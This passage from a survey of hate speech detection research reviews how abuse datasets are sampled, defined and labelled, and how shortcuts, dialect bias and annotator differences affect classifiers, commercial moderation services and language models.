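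In their 2025 review of 135 datasets, Wang, Caines and Hutchings still found gaps in documentation. They found no annotator demographics for 78 datasets and no clear account of quality checks for 69. Their collection includes many of the older datasets, so these totals cannot show whether recent papers document their data better.

The data itself is often hard to get. Yu and colleagues classed 51% of the 492 datasets they reviewed as publicly available, but could not open 21 of these because of wrong or dead links. Researchers who made datasets from tweets often published only the labels and tweet IDs, to comply with Twitter's rules and protect users. Anyone who wanted the text had to download it again, and by then the user or Twitter might have deleted it.

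Madukwe, Gao and Xue critically reviewed 17 hate speech datasets in their 2020 paper *In Data We Trust* and measured how many tweets were no longer available. In June 2020 they could recover 18,943 of the 80,000 tweets in a popular dataset by Founta and colleagues. In a dataset by Waseem and Hovy, they could recover none of the tweets in one batch and 2,412 of the 6,090 in the other. Two teams reporting results on the same named dataset may therefore have trained on quite different tweets.

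The losses may also change the mix of labels, since abusive tweets are more likely to disappear. Madukwe and colleagues cite a team that recovered 69,000 of Founta's tweets and found that 4% were hateful, compared with 7.5% in the original. But that team also found 20% abusive, up from 11%, which works out at about 5,000 more abusive tweets than the original had. Deletions can't add tweets, so the two sets of percentages must differ for some other reason as well. (Founta and colleagues later released an enlarged version with the full text.)

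### Why a third of the average dataset is abusive

On average, 35% of the content in the preprint's datasets was abusive, with each dataset weighted equally. The share ranged from 1% to 100%. These figures depend a good deal on what counts as abuse, because Vidgen and Derczynski included everything that annotators had not marked as harmless. For example, annotators of a well-known dataset by Davidson and colleagues labeled 5.8% of the tweets hate speech and another 77.4% merely offensive, so the preprint counts 83% of that dataset as abusive.

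The average share of abusive text in the datasets is far above what a random sample would contain. Madukwe and colleagues cite an estimate that at most 3% of tweets are derogatory, and attacks were rarer still in the random sample of Wikipedia comments. The difference comes mostly from purposive sampling, which means looking for text where abuse is likely. Wang, Caines and Hutchings found that 73 of the 135 datasets they reviewed relied on keywords or hashtags, 26 on pages or accounts that attract abuse, and 25 on users who send it. Many combined several methods.

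Each method affects what the data contains. A keyword search misses misspelt slurs and abuse without slurs. Samples from far-right communities are common, and Vidgen and Derczynski warn that a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise a right-wing style of writing instead of hatred. Some datasets take most of their abuse from a handful of people. Seven of the 135 datasets used scores from an existing model to select comments, in some cases Perspective's. Comments that Perspective underrates are less likely to be included in the new dataset, so a classifier trained on that dataset may underrate similar comments.

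Vidgen and Derczynski nevertheless defend purposive sampling as arguably necessary, because abuse is rare. In the Wikipedia study, annotators made more than 1,100 judgements for each attack they found in the random sample, compared with about 60 among comments by blocked users. A research group paying annotators by the comment could hardly afford to collect thousands of attacks through random sampling.

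Some researchers prefer to train on data in which hate speech is rare because it is rare in practice. Madukwe and colleagues reply that the usual learning methods need plenty of examples of each class. They cite Swamy and colleagues (2019), who found that models generalized better to other datasets when a larger share of their training data was abusive.

This is a good reason to enrich training data, but not test data, because precision depends on how common abuse is in the data. A program that flagged everything would have a precision of 35% on the average dataset and 1% on a site where one comment in a hundred is abusive. Researchers can enrich the training data and still test on a random sample.

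Abuse is rare, but that does not justify any particular way of finding it. Vidgen and Derczynski recommend mixing samples from different platforms, periods and kinds of user, so that no single search term or community dominates. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, want future collections to stay closer to the real-world distribution of hate speech. They accept that hate speech almost never turns up in random samples, so a builder who followed their advice would still have to compromise.

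### Which groups the datasets cover

A dataset may also cover abuse aimed at too few groups. Yu and colleagues compared the groups that researchers name in their definition of hate, the groups they try to collect or label comments about, and the groups that the comments mention. These can differ a great deal. A team might define hate speech as attacks on people's race, gender or religion, search only for insults to women, and end up with many comments about political parties.

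Of the 492 datasets, 64% named or measured at least one specific group. The most common categories were race (38%), gender (35%), religion (32%), sexuality (22%) and political affiliation (19%). Age, body image and social class were rare. The other 36% of datasets covered hate in general, without specifying a target group.

Gender was the most frequent target in the Spanish, French and Hindi-English datasets, while those in Arabic, Turkish, Bengali and Urdu dealt largely with religious hatred. This variation may reflect real differences in the abuse people face in those countries. It causes problems when a developer merges or translates datasets to build a multilingual classifier, because the classifier may learn little about attacks on Muslims from the French data, for example.

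Yu and colleagues searched 15 widely used datasets for words associated with eleven categories to see which groups appear in the text. In some datasets, a single category that the builders had not planned for accounted for up to 16% of the comments with a detected target. The annotators had no instructions for these comments, and Yu and colleagues expect that classifiers may behave unpredictably on them.

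The 16% is a rough figure. When the researchers checked 33 of the word list's matches by hand, 21 identified the right target, and the list was especially inaccurate for age and body image. The researchers also could not measure how many targets it missed. The counts of groups named in the papers are more reliable because people read the text to produce them. Those counts are discouraging for a charity that runs a forum for older people, because hardly any dataset is designed to cover insults about age.

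### Whether the field needs one definition

Definitions differ as much as targets do. Of the 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate*, 23 came with no definition of hate speech, 71 borrowed one from earlier work and 41 had their own. Fortuna and colleagues point out that some researchers define "abusive" by the speaker's intent to injure and others by the presumed effect on the reader. The drag queens' language in the previous section would not be abusive under the first definition but might be under the second, depending on who is reading.

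A new method may look better than an old one simply because its inventors used different data. To address this, Madukwe and colleagues want a benchmark, a shared dataset with a fixed division into training and test examples, like those that helped research on image recognition.

Wang, Caines and Hutchings think that the differences are natural and unavoidable. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who held that anyone studying something as complex as capitalism has to construct an "ideal type", a simplified model, not an average, that emphasizes some features and plays down others. The choice of features depends on what the observer values and wants to explain.

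On this view, every dataset reflects its creators' ideal type of hate speech. A team that looks for slurs will pick up open contempt but miss conspiracy theories about Jews controlling the world, which often use coded language instead of slurs. These may be caught by a team that studies propaganda, but that team may overlook insults in a quarrel between two Wikipedia editors. Since no definition can cover everything, Wang, Caines and Hutchings want researchers to write down their assumptions and judge each dataset by how well it suits its purpose.

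Fortuna and colleagues also doubt on political grounds that one definition could serve everyone, because whoever defines hate speech decides which groups deserve protection and which speech a moderator should punish. They ask researchers to narrow their definitions, describe the place and culture each definition applies to, and name the groups a model is meant to protect.

Engineers can use a fixed dataset to compare two learning methods even if they disagree with its definition of toxicity. But the method that scores higher may be the wrong one for a particular site. Vidgen and Derczynski doubt the value of further general-purpose datasets. They recommend starting from a specific, well-defined problem and choosing the data and labels to suit it.

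The argument from ideal types explains why datasets differ, but it doesn't justify the 23 that have no definition. It also depends on builders having a purpose definite enough to test. Wang, Caines and Hutchings sorted the goals of their 135 datasets into eight groups, sometimes inferring a goal from context. The largest groups were supporting automation or model development (39), promoting research, including on neglected languages (34), addressing research gaps (28) and benchmarking (20).

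These are mostly goals for researchers. Some of the 39 datasets in the largest group may have been built with a moderation tool in mind, but none of the eight groups is a use case such as ordering a review queue or removing posts automatically. Almost any labelled dataset promotes research, so that goal does little to help a builder decide whether mild insults should count, whereas someone planning to delete comments automatically would have to decide.

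### Laws, platform rules and advice to users

In *HATEPRISM*, Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues (2025) give the clearest figures on intended use. They compared the laws of 14 countries, the rules of 14 social media platforms and 38 papers that introduced hate speech datasets in 20 languages. They favoured papers with many citations or from respected venues, but where a language had few datasets, they took most or all of them. The sample is small and not random, but it leans towards work that other researchers rely on.

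Of the 38 papers, 66% gave a clear definition of hate speech. Only 16% had checked the definition against national law, and three papers referred to the rules of the platform the data came from. Just one paper advised readers on how to use the dataset or its labels.

The low figure for national law is the least worrying of these. Countries define hate speech differently, and in the United States freedom of speech protects it. A newspaper may also want to remove insults that are legal everywhere. Checking a definition against the law matters if a classifier will help a platform meet a legal duty to delete posts, but it would be of little use to a political scientist comparing how rude two parties are.

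Platform rules better reflect what moderators do every day, but a dataset that followed them closely could soon go out of date. Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic hate speech, as Wang, Caines and Hutchings note, and a post that broke the rules when annotators saw it may be acceptable a year later. Some platforms also give researchers little to follow. Rizwan and colleagues found no strict definition of hate speech in the rules of Telegram, WhatsApp, TikTok or Gab.

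The lack of advice on use is harder to excuse, because giving it requires no agreement about law or policy. Dataset builders could explain in two sentences, for example, that their annotators counted all swearing as abuse, so the labels might suit a children's game but not a political forum. Wulczyn and colleagues came closer than most to giving such advice, since they chose their threshold for a specific purpose, counting attacks on Wikipedia.

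*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) examines one mismatch with platform rules in detail. Instagram may allow users to share a hateful post to challenge it or raise awareness, but asks them to make that intent clear. So a woman who posts a screenshot of a racist message she received to show what she has to deal with is within the rules, even though the text is the same as in the original message.

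The team reviewed 42 papers on datasets of online abuse from 2016 to 2024. Twenty mentioned intent in their instructions or definitions. Fifteen gave annotators some context, either the surrounding conversation or details about the user or post. Fourteen asked annotators to identify the target. Only three did all of these. Annotators of the other datasets often had to guess what a post's author meant, or ignore it.

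This does not mean that every dataset should record intent. Wang, Koneru and colleagues acknowledge that giving annotators more context can lower their agreement and raise privacy concerns. Platforms also differ in how much they rely on intent. Rizwan and colleagues found that TikTok has no strict definition, but Wang, Koneru and colleagues quote a TikTok policy covering content that "intends to or does attack" a protected group. A moderator there could act on the effect of a post without knowing why someone wrote it.

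The same team looked at 168 papers on detection algorithms. Of these, 99 focused on comparing models on performance measures, and only two described models that took account of a policy or set of rules. Researchers need performance comparisons to make progress, but a moderator who has to apply a particular rulebook would learn little from them about whether a model can follow it.

*Detecting Harmful Content on Online Platforms* (Arora, Nakov and colleagues, 2023) makes a broader comparison, surveying detection research alongside platforms' moderation policies. It finds that the kinds of abuse platforms want to curb differ from the kinds researchers work on. *Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (2024) takes up this finding. It notes that researchers have studied hate speech and toxic language widely but have done little on other material that platforms moderate, such as sexually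 explicit content and posts about illegal drugs. Its dataset aims to fill part of this gap.

The shortage of research on drug sales reflects on the field's priorities more than its methods, since it doesn't make a hate speech classifier any worse. Researchers can also have good reasons to depart from what platforms want. A company may neglect a form of abuse because it affects few users or costs too much to police, and an independent dataset could help show how much of it there is. Measuring neglected abuse is also a use, and the dataset's builders would need to choose their sample and labels to suit it.

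## Experiments on what classifiers learn from the labels

Since 2017, researchers have run many experiments on how a dataset's contents affect the classifiers trained on it. They often use texts that differ in one respect, such as the group a sentence mentions, and check whether the classifier's scores differ. Most of the experiments in this section date from 2017 to 2021 and tested models that are now outdated, but studies from 2025 and 2026 found some of the same faults in commercial services and large language models.

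### How a word becomes evidence

Suppose that a training set contains 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic, and that the word "Muslim" appears in 100 of them. The counts are invented:

| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "Muslim" | 80 | 20 |
| Does not contain it | 920 | 8,980 |

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on these comments. A model that could use only this word would learn to call all 100 comments toxic, because that produces 20 errors, while calling them harmless produces 80. A model that gives scores would learn to give them a high score. The word occurs in 8% of toxic comments and 0.22% of harmless ones, so its presence multiplies the odds of toxicity by 36. Those odds are 1 to 9 for the average comment, so they are 4 to 1 for a comment with the word, which is a score of 0.8. "My dentist is Muslim" contains no other evidence for or against toxicity,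 so it scores about 0.8.

The training has worked as intended, since the rule is right four times out of five in this collection. But the model can make many more errors on a site with a different mix of comments. If 2,000 comments a month on a local news site mention Muslims and 40 of those are toxic, the rule flags all 2,000, and 1,960 are false alarms.

A more capable model could rely more on the insults in the 80 toxic comments and less on the word "Muslim", but it has only 20 harmless comments from which to learn that the word means little by itself. Researchers call relying on the word a shortcut, because it gives the right answer on the training data for the wrong reason.

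Real datasets can be just as lopsided. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, 2017) examined 127,820 labelled Wikipedia comments after early classifiers gave high scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, so a comment containing it was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. In the test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic, and at that rate more than half of the comments containing "gay" would be toxic. "Heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere.

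To measure the effect, the team filled templates such as "I hate all ___" and "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" with many identity terms, producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since the rest of the wording is the same for every group, a difference in error rates between "gay" and "Canadian" must come from the term. The classifier flagged harmless sentences much more often for some terms than for others.

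### What rebalancing repaired

Dixon and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by adding harmless text to the training data. They took 4,620 passages containing the worst-affected terms from Wikipedia articles, enough that text containing each term was toxic about as often as comments in general. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages.

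Rebalancing reduced the total gap between the terms' false-positive rates and the overall rate by 29%. The gap grew slightly in the control, so the improvement did not come just from having more data. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. This is a good result for a method that required almost no new labelling, but most of the gap remained.

The method also requires someone to list the affected words in advance. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) swapped people's names in four genres of English text and found that the names of popular personalities could change a model's output. A classifier could learn to treat a politician's name as toxic because it appears mostly in angry comments, and few people would think to list every politician.

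Models that process whole sentences have the same weakness. *SS-BERT* (2021) reports that a classifier based on BERT, a language model that represents each word in light of the words around it, still gave too much weight to identity terms and too little to their context. The researchers changed the training to limit the importance of those terms, which again requires a list of them.

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" harmless, and offered three other remedies. One of them, blindness, removes from the classifier's input which identity a comment names, so the two sentences must get the same score. Equal scores are right for this pair but would be wrong for "that's so gay", because "that's so straight" is not an equivalent insult.

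The effect of the remaining bias on users depends on how a site uses the scores, so a bias test on the classifier alone cannot measure it. Dixon and colleagues give three cases. If a site deletes comments above a threshold, its users will find it harder to discuss anything that involves the word "gay". If moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word appear sooner and other comments appear later. If the site publishes the reviewed comments in batches, the bias may not affect authors.

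### Football and one prolific author

Classifiers also learn shortcuts other than identity terms. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) reduced the labels in six datasets to abusive or not abusive, then trained the same simple classifier on each. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. They averaged it over the two classes and reported it out of 100.

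The team also checked what share of the abusive posts in each dataset contained a word from a list of abusive words. Abuse without such words should be harder to detect, and scores were generally lower on datasets that had more of it. The exception was Waseem and Hovy's collection of tweets, the most popular dataset in the field. Only 44% of its abusive tweets contained a listed word, but the classifier scored 80.5.

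Much of the explanation was that the classifier had learned to associate football with abuse. Waseem and Hovy had searched for terms likely to turn up abuse, and many of the sexist tweets they found were about whether women should commentate on football matches. The words most strongly associated with abuse in the data included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". When Wiegand and colleagues ran the classifier on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport, it labelled 70% of them abusive. The researchers read the tweets and judged that 5% or less were abusive.

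The dataset also has very few abusive authors. One account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising one person's favourite phrases. This weakens the case for giving classifiers information about authors. Wiegand and colleagues point to two studies, one by Mishra and colleagues, that reported benefits from doing so but tested only on this dataset, where the author's identity is almost enough to predict the label.

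Wiegand and colleagues recommend testing a classifier on a different dataset from the one it was trained on, because the shortcuts are unlikely to work there. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored only about 61 on Wikipedia comments and on a more representative collection of tweets by Founta and colleagues. Classifiers trained on either the Wikipedia comments or Founta and colleagues' tweets scored about 85 on the other. Open abuse seems to be similar enough on Twitter and Wikipedia for a classifier to transfer between them.

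But the six datasets came from different sources, so sampling may not explain all the differences between them. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the effect of source from that of sampling method by taking samples of 20,000 comments from each of two Jigsaw collections. They chose some samples at random and others by topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". Selecting by topic lowered F1 for abusive comments from 66 to 52 on the Wikipedia data and from 34 to 29 on Civil Comments. The difference between the random samples from the two collections was larger, at 32 points.

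Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling strategy. But their sources differ in labeling as well as website, since Jigsaw used different annotators and arrangements for each. Still, a newspaper looking for training data should probably first check whether the comments resemble its own.

### Scores that fell when the authors changed

Some published results on Waseem and Hovy's tweets were higher than 80.5. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, examined two methods with reported F1 scores of 93 and 94. In both, test data had leaked into the training. One team had built its numerical representations of words from the whole dataset, including the test tweets. The other had duplicated hateful tweets before dividing the data, so copies of the same tweet ended up in both the training and test sets.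 The scores fell to 73 and 80 once Arango and colleagues corrected these mistakes.

They then divided the data so that no author appeared in both the training and test sets. The two methods now found only 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets, and their F1 scores were 44 and 35. The earlier scores were for three classes and these are for two, so the drop can't be measured exactly. But a filter that misses at least 85% of hateful tweets from new authors is not much use to moderators, who need it to work on people outside the training data.

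Arango and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by allowing at most 250 tweets per author in each class and adding hateful tweets from Davidson's 2017 dataset. They trained classifiers on the new dataset and tested them on the SemEval 2019 dataset, which concerns hatred of women and immigrants. F1 for hateful tweets rose from about 21 to 53 with one method and 62 with the other, even though the new training set was half the size of the original.

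This improvement is smaller than it seems, because 42% of the tweets in the SemEval data are hateful and a program that flagged every tweet would get an F1 of 59. With each author's share limited, the classifiers found many more hateful tweets, but they also flagged 58% and 68% of the harmless ones. The limit removed one shortcut, but the classifiers still did not recognise hate speech very well.

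### Different things under the same label

A classifier may also fail on a new dataset because its annotators meant something different by the label. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared the labels in six datasets. They turned each comment into a list of numbers, using a method that gives similar numbers to words with similar uses. They then averaged the lists for each label, so labels applied to similar language should have similar averages.

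Labels with similar meanings were often applied to different kinds of comments. Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets were closer to toxic Wikipedia comments than to tweets that another team had labelled misogynous. "Toxic" and "aggressive" are both meant as general terms for bad behaviour, but the comments given these labels were quite different. Labels could also conflict within one dataset. In Jigsaw's first competition data, insults are supposed to be a kind of toxic comment, but 301 comments are labelled "insult" and not "toxic".

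The researchers also tested Perspective on all six datasets. It got a higher F1 for toxicity on Davidson's 2017 tweets than on Jigsaw's Wikipedia comments, even though Jigsaw also made Perspective. This may be because toxicity is more common in the Davidson dataset. About 83% of its tweets are hateful or offensive, so flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 91, while flagging every Wikipedia comment would give 18.

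Perspective did better on Davidson's hate speech than on SemEval's, although hateful tweets made up only about a quarter of the Davidson test and 42% of the SemEval test, so prevalence does not explain the difference. The two teams had probably collected different kinds of hate speech under the same name. A developer who merges their datasets because the labels match would train a classifier on two different tasks.

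### African American English

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested whether classifiers flag African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, more often than standard American English. They trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, then tested the classifiers on tweets from an earlier project, which had matched tweets' locations to census data to learn which words were typical of different populations. From these tweets they selected 1.1 million by users who wrote mostly in language associated with Black Americans ("black-aligned") and 14.5 million by users who wrote mostly in language associated with white Americans ("white-aligned").

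The researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group. These are the average shares that the classifiers flagged under one label from each dataset:

| Training data | Label | Black-aligned tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
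| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

No one had labelled the tested tweets for abuse, so these figures do not show how many flags were mistakes. Some of the difference could come from vocabulary. For example, "bitch" appeared in 1.7% of the black-aligned tweets and 0.5% of the white-aligned ones.

Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the test on tweets that all contained the same word. Most gaps shrank, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the "-a" variant of the n-word, the classifier trained on Davidson's data labelled 58% of black-aligned tweets and 65% of white-aligned ones as hate speech. But among tweets containing "bitch", the classifier trained on Founta's data labelled black-aligned tweets as hate speech 2.7 times as often as white-aligned ones. Differences in how often the two groups use the word cannot explain this gap.

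According to Razo and Kübler's summary, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that annotators who were insensitive to African American English introduced the bias into the labels, and classifiers then learned it. Annotators labelled fewer tweets in the dialect as abusive when Sap and colleagues drew their attention to the dialect and the tweeter's likely race.

Errors in how annotators label a dialect are harder to repair than the imbalance in the Wikipedia data. The Wikipedia comments calling people "gay" as an insult were toxic, and the data only lacked enough harmless uses of the word. If annotators mislabel a dialect, collecting more tweets in it and giving them to the same annotators reproduces the mistake.

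Davidson and colleagues advise against using the datasets to enforce rules but still consider them valuable for academic research. That seems too generous for research that compares communities, because such research could measure dialect instead of abuse.

### Functional tests and the commercial services

In 2021 Röttger and colleagues released HateCheck to show which kinds of sentence a classifier gets wrong, which an overall score cannot show. Its 3,728 short test cases are arranged in 29 functional tests, each of which checks a particular ability, such as recognising a misspelt slur or telling hate speech from counter-speech that quotes it to object to it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports that the BERT classifiers in the original HateCheck study made about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups.

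Röttger and colleagues also tested Perspective. It had fewer problems than the research models but still struggled with counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025). *Lost in Moderation* is a much larger audit, covering Perspective and four other services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The auditors sent the services more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four datasets in which half the texts were hateful.

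Results depended heavily on the type of hate speech. On Civil Comments, Perspective missed 21% of the hateful comments and flagged 3% of the harmless ones, though it may have had an advantage because its developer, Jigsaw, had supplied the labels. It missed 75% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of statements that demean minorities, mostly without slurs. Amazon's service missed 52% of them.

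Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was nevertheless 0.83, so it usually gave a hateful statement a higher score than a harmless one. It also flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements, so there was room to lower the threshold. The scores would have helped moderators somewhat in ordering a queue, but a site that deleted comments at the auditors' threshold would have left most of the hateful statements up.

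Google's service had the opposite problem. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of them were harmless. A site that relied on it would have flagged almost any mention of Jews, hateful or not.

To test whether identity terms were responsible, the auditors replaced words for minorities with words for the corresponding majority and compared the scores. They used about 25,700 pairs of sentences based on Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,200 based on real posts from the HateXplain dataset. Most of the minority terms raised the scores, and those for LGBT people did so on every service. The average increase for "gay" was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move a harmless comment from 0.5 past a threshold of 0.7. Sentences with terms for Latinos usually scored slightly lower than those with "white".

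A model could learn such a rule from HateXplain, where 85% of the sentences containing one of the neutral minority terms are labeled "hate speech". The link between the terms and the label is even stronger there than in the invented example about the word "Muslim".

The auditors also masked individual words to see which contributed most to the mistakes. Identity terms were prominent in the false alarms, while words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to misses. Two of them then sorted about 2,000 mistakes by hand. Neutral statements that only named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms but only 6% of Perspective's. Perspective's maker had published the rebalancing method years earlier, which might explain the difference, but outsiders cannot check how either company trained its model.

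Some of the apparent mistakes were probably correct classifications. The auditors judged 13% of Perspective's false alarms in this sample to be hateful and 11% of its misses to be harmless. The services' true error rates are therefore slightly lower, but these cases are far too few to explain why Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen statements.

More training data of the usual kind may not help classifiers much with hate speech that contains no slurs. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021), in *Implicitly abusive language*, argue that such speech is hard to learn from existing datasets, and propose dividing it into subtypes and studying each separately. Negative stereotypes and sarcasm, for example, share little vocabulary, so examples of one are unlikely to help a classifier detect the other.

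### Language models and hatred of women

Large language models can classify a comment from written instructions, without needing a labelled dataset of abuse from which they could learn shortcuts. Wang and Song tested whether four of these models apply the same standard to every group. In September 2026, they queried DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash using the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants.

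All four models had an average accuracy of at least 95% across HateCheck's hateful and harmless cases. But Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. MiniMax missed almost none of the hateful statements about women, so the problem is not inevitable.

The models also had to explain their answers. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. It made this kind of switch in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but moderators who read these explanations would get inconsistent advice.

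Some of these answers are easier to defend than Wang and Song allow. "Women like you" often refers to a type of person the speaker dislikes, and "that woman" is an ordinary way to point someone out. Speakers rarely mention that someone is trans unless it matters to what they are saying. The swapped sentences therefore differ slightly in meaning, even though their grammar is the same. This defence does not work for "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

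Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gaps for women shrank only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. It does not mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed more hatred of immigrants than before, with the explanation that immigrants were not on the list. People writing policies for such models evidently have to be careful about omissions and cannot assume that naming a group is enough to protect it.

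The false alarms had a different cause, mostly reclaimed slurs. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of the 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On templates that were identical for all seven groups, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 points. The raw rates therefore overstate the effect of mentioning Black people.

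All four models disagreed with HateCheck in 26 cases, 24 of which involved abuse of individuals or of groups that HateCheck does not treat as protected. For instance, the models labelled "You are human garbage" hate speech, while HateCheck counts it as harmless because it does not attack a protected group. A forum that bans all personal abuse would want it flagged. A researcher measuring hatred of women would be more concerned about the other errors, because Hy4 would understate how common misogyny is relative to other hatred.

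All four models come from Chinese developers, and Wang and Song tried only two versions of the instructions. Other models or instructions might do better.

### Whether artificial sentences resemble real posts

Few people write comments like the test template "I am a Taoist person, ask me anything". Real posts are longer, refer to other posts and contain jokes, so a classifier that fails on templates might do better on real posts, where it has more context. Wang and Song acknowledge this limit, and the auditors of the commercial services found that the effect of swapping a term varied more in real posts than in templates.

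Templates can also make a classifier look better than it is. Google's service flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, but swapping the word "Muslim" for a majority term made little difference. The auditors suspect that related words such as "Islam", which their list of swaps did not cover, triggered the flags.

Borkan and colleagues measured this kind of bias on real comments instead of artificial text, using the identity labels in the Civil Comments data. But real comments about different groups can differ in more than the group they mention, a problem that templates avoid. If comments about Muslims contain more sarcasm than comments about Christians, for example, a classifier could make more errors on them even if it doesn't react to the word "Muslim".

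The two methods therefore work best together. They agree on LGBT terms, for which the auditors found higher scores in both templates and real posts. The football experiment is further evidence that shortcuts affect real text as well as artificial sentences, since the classifier wrongly flagged about two thirds of the 500 real tweets.

None of these experiments measures the error rate on a particular site, because the researchers chose the sentences or kept only posts containing certain words. A bias against the word "Taoist" causes almost no errors on a local newspaper's site if its readers never discuss Taoism, but a similar bias against the word "gay" could make the classifier useless on a support forum for gay teenagers, where half the comments might contain that word.

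## Annotation studies: who judges a comment and what they are shown

People who did not label a dataset may disagree with a classifier even if it reproduces the labels perfectly. Researchers have studied this by varying who judges a comment and how much of the conversation they see. Their experiments bear on two of HELM's criticisms, that toxicity depends on the annotator and that the standard datasets lack context.

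### Beliefs, identity and experience

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts contained swearing but attacked nobody (one complained about mosquito bites), five were in African American English, and five expressed prejudice against Black people in clean language. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including a set the researchers call a scale of racist beliefs, which measured denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

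The higher people scored on that scale, the less racist they found the prejudiced posts (correlation -0.57). Differences in these beliefs statistically account for about a third of the variation in the ratings. Conservatives also gave lower racism ratings (-0.44), while people who thought hate speech did serious harm gave higher ones (0.53). The annotator's race mattered much less, with Black participants rating the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants 3.59.

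Black and white participants did not differ reliably in their ratings of the posts in African American English, so hiring Black annotators may not remove the bias against the dialect. Political views may matter more. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. Conservatives rated posts in the dialect as both more offensive and more racist than liberals did. Both studies asked for personal opinions and gave no definition of racism or offensiveness, so annotators with detailed instructions might differ less.

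Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings in the second study. On the prejudiced posts, the scores correlated slightly better with the racism ratings of people high on the racist beliefs scale (0.29) than with those of people low on it (0.17). The researchers suggest that Perspective underestimates racism much as the first group does. The evidence for this is thin, because the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, and a correlation shows only whether two sets of scores rank posts alike, so it can't show whether either set is too low.

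A much larger survey looked beyond race and politics. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 Americans rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, five people to a comment. They then estimated how each trait changed the odds that someone would call a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant:

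| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | Religion is not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Is a parent | Is not | 1.33 |
| Belongs to a racial or ethnic minority | Does not | 1.13 |
| Has seen others targeted | Has not | 0.78 |

If straight participants called 20% of comments toxic, for example, odds 1.64 times as high would mean that otherwise similar LGBTQ+ participants called 29% toxic. Men and women did not differ significantly, and neither did liberals and conservatives, perhaps because the comments covered all kinds of subjects and the effects of politics cancelled out.

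Participants in the survey disagreed about 85% of the comments, partly because of how disagreement was defined and which comments were chosen. Ratings ran from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and a single "slightly" among four "not at all"s counted as disagreement. The researchers had also deliberately chosen contentious comments. Half of them had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, the range where people in a pilot study had agreed least.

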